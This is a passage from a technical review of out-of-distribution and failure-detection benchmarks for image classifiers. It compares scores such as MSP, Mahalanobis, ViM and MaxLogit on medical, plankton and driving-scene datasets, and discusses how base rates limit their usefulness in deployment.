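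Last-layer Mahalanobis leads MSP by almost 10 points when both the tumour and the imaging conditions change, but by only 1 point when the tumour alone changes. Much of the advantage of feature-based scores on this task therefore seems to come from detecting differences in imaging. In the histology data, covariate shift is clearly easier to detect than semantic shift only with the full Mahalanobis detector, although Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier summarise the benchmark as showing that it is easier.

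It is unclear whether a detector should reject images of the new tumours. Every crop still shows a dividing cell, a look-alike or neither, so one of the network's three labels is always correct. Gutbrod and colleagues count a dataset as near-OOD when they expect the classifier to become unreliable on it. If the classifier still works on a new tumour type, the detector should accept those images, and a low AUROC does not mean it has failed.

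The surgery task has a similar problem. Its far-OOD data include 1,000 images of bowel polyps, and only ten of them show an instrument, so "no instrument" is the correct label for the other 990. MSP's AUROC on the polyp images was 28%, which partly reflects justified confidence in that label.

Surgical smoke is a natural covariate shift, but the results are hard to interpret because of how the researchers divided the videos. On frames with moderate smoke, where the instrument is still clearly visible, MSP had an AUROC of 24% and the full Mahalanobis detector 46%. The smoke is often away from the instrument, so it may barely affect the network. But the clear test frames all come from one operation that was absent from the training data, while the smoky frames come from five operations, four of which also supplied training frames. The smoky frames may therefore be more similar to the training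 data than the clear ones are, for reasons unrelated to smoke.

### Silent failures in biomedical images

Measuring whether the classifier is wrong avoids having to decide which images count as novel. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) studied silent failures, which are wrong predictions made with high confidence. The study used chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions, microscope images of cells and CT images of lung nodules.

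The researchers created three types of shift. For corruption shifts, they added blur, noise or distortion to images, or changed their brightness. For acquisition shifts, they left images from particular hospitals, collections or laboratory batches out of the training data. For manifestation shifts, they left out a subtype of a disease, such as lung nodules with spiky edges. The last two types use real, unaltered images.

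The table shows AURC, for which lower is better. The confidence branch is an extra network output trained to estimate whether the prediction is right.

| Data and shift | MSP | MSP with dropout | ConfidNet | Deep Gamblers | Confidence branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, no shift | 15.3% | 14.9% | 15.1% | 19.4% | 14.7% |
| X-rays, new source | 23.1% | 22.1% | 22.8% | 32.8% | 23.5% |
| Skin, no shift | 0.54% | 0.54% | 0.58% | 0.81% | 0.80% |
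| Skin, new hospital | 0.80% | 0.80% | 0.81% | 1.32% | 0.88% |
| Skin, new subtypes | 49.3% | 49.3% | 51.1% | 46.8% | 45.5% |
| Cells, no shift | 13.3% | 12.6% | 21.9% | 10.6% | 12.9% |
| Cells, new batches | 32.4% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 38.1% | 51.4% |
| Nodules, no shift | 6.7% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Nodules, new subtypes | 12.1% | 11.5% | 15.7% | 15.0% | 20.2% |

No score consistently beat MSP across the 13 comparisons, which include the corruption shifts. ConfidNet and the confidence branch each beat MSP in five comparisons, and Deep Gamblers beat it in four. Averaging the softmax over dropout runs was the most reliable improvement, with eight wins, four ties and one loss.

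On the two-class skin task, MSP's AURC was 0.54% with no shift, the lowest of the four tasks. On new lesion subtypes it was 49.3%, about what random guessing would give with two labels, and no other confidence score did much better. The labels were still "benign" and "malignant", but many benign lesions in the new subtypes had the rough skin and irregular shapes of malignant lesions in the training data.

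Rankings also changed within a single type of shift. The confidence branch was the best score when skin images came from one new hospital but did poorly when they came from another. Dropout improved results on brightened X-rays and worsened them on darkened ones. Results at one new hospital may therefore be a poor guide to results at another.

Several of these methods require training a different classifier, so their AURCs can't show which score ranks errors best. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest that relying on AURC may have hidden some trends. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) uses the same classifier for different scores wherever possible, which avoids much of the problem of comparing scores across classifiers. It covers medical images from 28 × 28 to 512 × 512 pixels and also finds no advanced score that consistently beats the softmax baseline.

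### Plankton, bubbles and unrelated photographs

The plankton test has more classes than any of the medical OOD tasks, and detection was much easier. Han, He and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*, tested 22 detectors on underwater images from Daya Bay in southern China. They divided the 92 categories of an existing dataset into three groups:

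- 54 categories of plankton that matter for monitoring, such as jellyfish that can block a power station's cooling system, served as ID data.
- 26 rarer or less important categories, including some larval stages, served as near-OOD data.
- 12 categories of bubbles, body fragments and other particles served as far-OOD data.

All three groups come from the same image collection, so a detector can't succeed by recognising a different camera. The bubbles and particles are clutter that the camera naturally records. The unfamiliar plankton are also real, but novel only because the researchers held them out. A second far-OOD group consists of seven general datasets, such as CIFAR-10 and MNIST, whose images would never appear in a seawater sample. The table gives AUROCs.

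| Detector | Held-out plankton | Bubbles and particles | General datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | 96.3% | 97.6% | 99.97% |
| Mahalanobis | 93.4% | 96.7% | 99.98% |
| Residual | 90.5% | 95.7% | 99.97% |
| KNN | 94.9% | 95.2% | 98.1% |
| Energy | 94.7% | 87.5% | 94.1% |
| MSP | 94.4% | 93.5% | 87.6% |
| ASH | 91.9% | 91.9% | 74.2% |

ViM led on both kinds of underwater image, and Han and colleagues attribute this to its use of both features and logits. With r(x) for the Residual measure and α for a constant that puts the two parts on the same scale, its confidence score is equivalent to

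ViM(x) = −E(x) − α r(x)

The energy term works well on held-out plankton, and Residual works well on bubbles and particles. ViM, which combines the two, beats each of them on both groups.

MSP performed best on the held-out plankton and worst on the general datasets, although the labels "near" and "far" would suggest the opposite. A test using only CIFAR or MNIST images would have greatly exaggerated Mahalanobis's advantage over MSP, since MSP slightly outperformed Mahalanobis on the held-out plankton.

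Han and colleagues trained nine network designs and reported each detector's results on the design that suited it best, which favours every detector. The best design could differ between groups. For Energy, it was a DenseNet on held-out plankton and a vision transformer on the other two groups, so a laboratory using one network might not get all three results.

### A task with few classes can be harder than ImageNet

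The number of classes predicts difficulty poorly in the medical and plankton results. The table compares the near-OOD AUROC of MSP with that of the best detector on each task. It excludes the full Mahalanobis detector because its layer weights are fitted.

| Task | Classes | MSP | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 1,000 | 76.0% | 81.4% (SCALE) |
| Plankton | 54 | 94.4% | 96.3% (ViM) |
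| Surgery | 7 | 50.2% | 81.1% (ViM) |
| Histology | 3 | 55.9% | 65.8% (Residual) |
| Brain scans | 2 | 53.5% | 98.4% (ViM) |

The histology dataset has three classes and images not much larger than CIFAR's, but its best AUROC is almost 16 points below ImageNet's. The brain-signal study, with three training classes, also found detection hard. One reason may be a lack of training data, as the histology set has only 2,328 labelled crops from 50 slides. The plankton networks were also very accurate, mostly at 95% to 96%, so there were few misclassified images that could be confused with OOD ones when using MSP.

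MSP fails almost completely on the brain-scan task, while ViM nearly solves it. Difficulty therefore depends on the detection score as well as the data, so a single detector's AUROC can't establish how complex a dataset is.

### Unfamiliar objects in street scenes

A driving image can contain a small unknown object in an otherwise familiar scene. The network performs segmentation, assigning a class to every pixel, and the detector has to find the pixels that belong to the unknown object. Hendrycks and colleagues built two datasets for this task, both with images of 720 × 1,280 pixels.

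StreetHazards was made entirely in a driving simulator. The researchers trained networks on 12 classes in three virtual towns and tested them in two others, where they had inserted 250 different objects, including animals, furniture and aircraft. Because the objects are rendered within the scene, they have the right lighting, which pasted pictures often lack. But their sizes and positions are not always realistic, and ordinary pixels may also look unfamiliar to the networks because the towns are new.

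BDD-Anomaly uses real driving images with 18 classes. The researchers held out motorcycles, bicycles and trains by removing every image containing them from the training data. The novelty is therefore artificial even though the scenes are natural, since a driving system would normally learn to recognise bicycles.

In this table, FPR95 instead means the share of ordinary pixels that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

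| Score | StreetHazards, AUROC | StreetHazards, FPR95 | BDD-Anomaly, AUROC | BDD-Anomaly, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 87.7% | 33.7% | 87.7% | 24.5% |
| MaxLogit | 89.3% | 26.5% | 92.6% | 14.0% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 69.9% | 79.4% | 90.8% | 16.6% |
| Autoencoder | 66.1% | 91.7% | 64.0% | 74.1% |

Despite its AUROC of 92.6% on BDD-Anomaly, MaxLogit would produce mostly false alarms at the threshold that catches 95% of the pixels in unfamiliar objects. These objects fill only 0.83% of an image on average, or about 7,600 of 921,600 pixels. MaxLogit would also flag about 128,000 ordinary pixels, so only about one flagged pixel in 19 would belong to an unfamiliar object. In Lost and Found, an earlier dataset of small road hazards, the objects fill 0.11% of the image. At the same detection rates, fewer than one flagged pixel in 100 would be correct.

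In driving scenes, MaxLogit can outperform MSP even without many classes. Many false alarms occur along the edges of familiar objects. Where a road meets a pavement, the network may split its probability between the two classes, which lowers MSP. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the largest logit can stay high as the prediction changes from one class to the other. A scene with many objects has many such edges, so it can cause the same problem as having many similar classes.

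These results date from 2019, and most of them come from a single network design. They show why small objects make detection difficult, but they can't be used to tell which detector works best on driving data in 2026.

### From benchmarks to actual use

None of these studies ran a rejection method in a working clinic, monitoring station or vehicle, and there is no other known study of one in operation. Even the tests with natural shifts, such as smoke, bubbles and images from other hospitals, use collections that researchers sorted and labelled afterwards. These collections don't record how often novel inputs arrive or what people do when the system rejects one.

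A detector's usefulness can depend greatly on how often novel inputs occur. Han and colleagues note that most images from a plankton camera are noise. If 900 of 1,000 images show bubbles or particles and 100 show target plankton, then at the threshold that accepts 95 of the target images, ViM also accepts about 124 of the others. This means 57% of the images it accepts show bubbles or particles, compared with 78% for MSP.

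Gutbrod and colleagues expect clinical systems to receive mostly ID images, but their OOD test sets for histology and surgery are, on average, 24 and 59 times as large as the corresponding ID test sets. If 100 of 10,000 scans are OOD, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID scans wrongly rejects the other 495. Even if the detector also catches all 100 OOD scans, 83% of its rejections are wrong.
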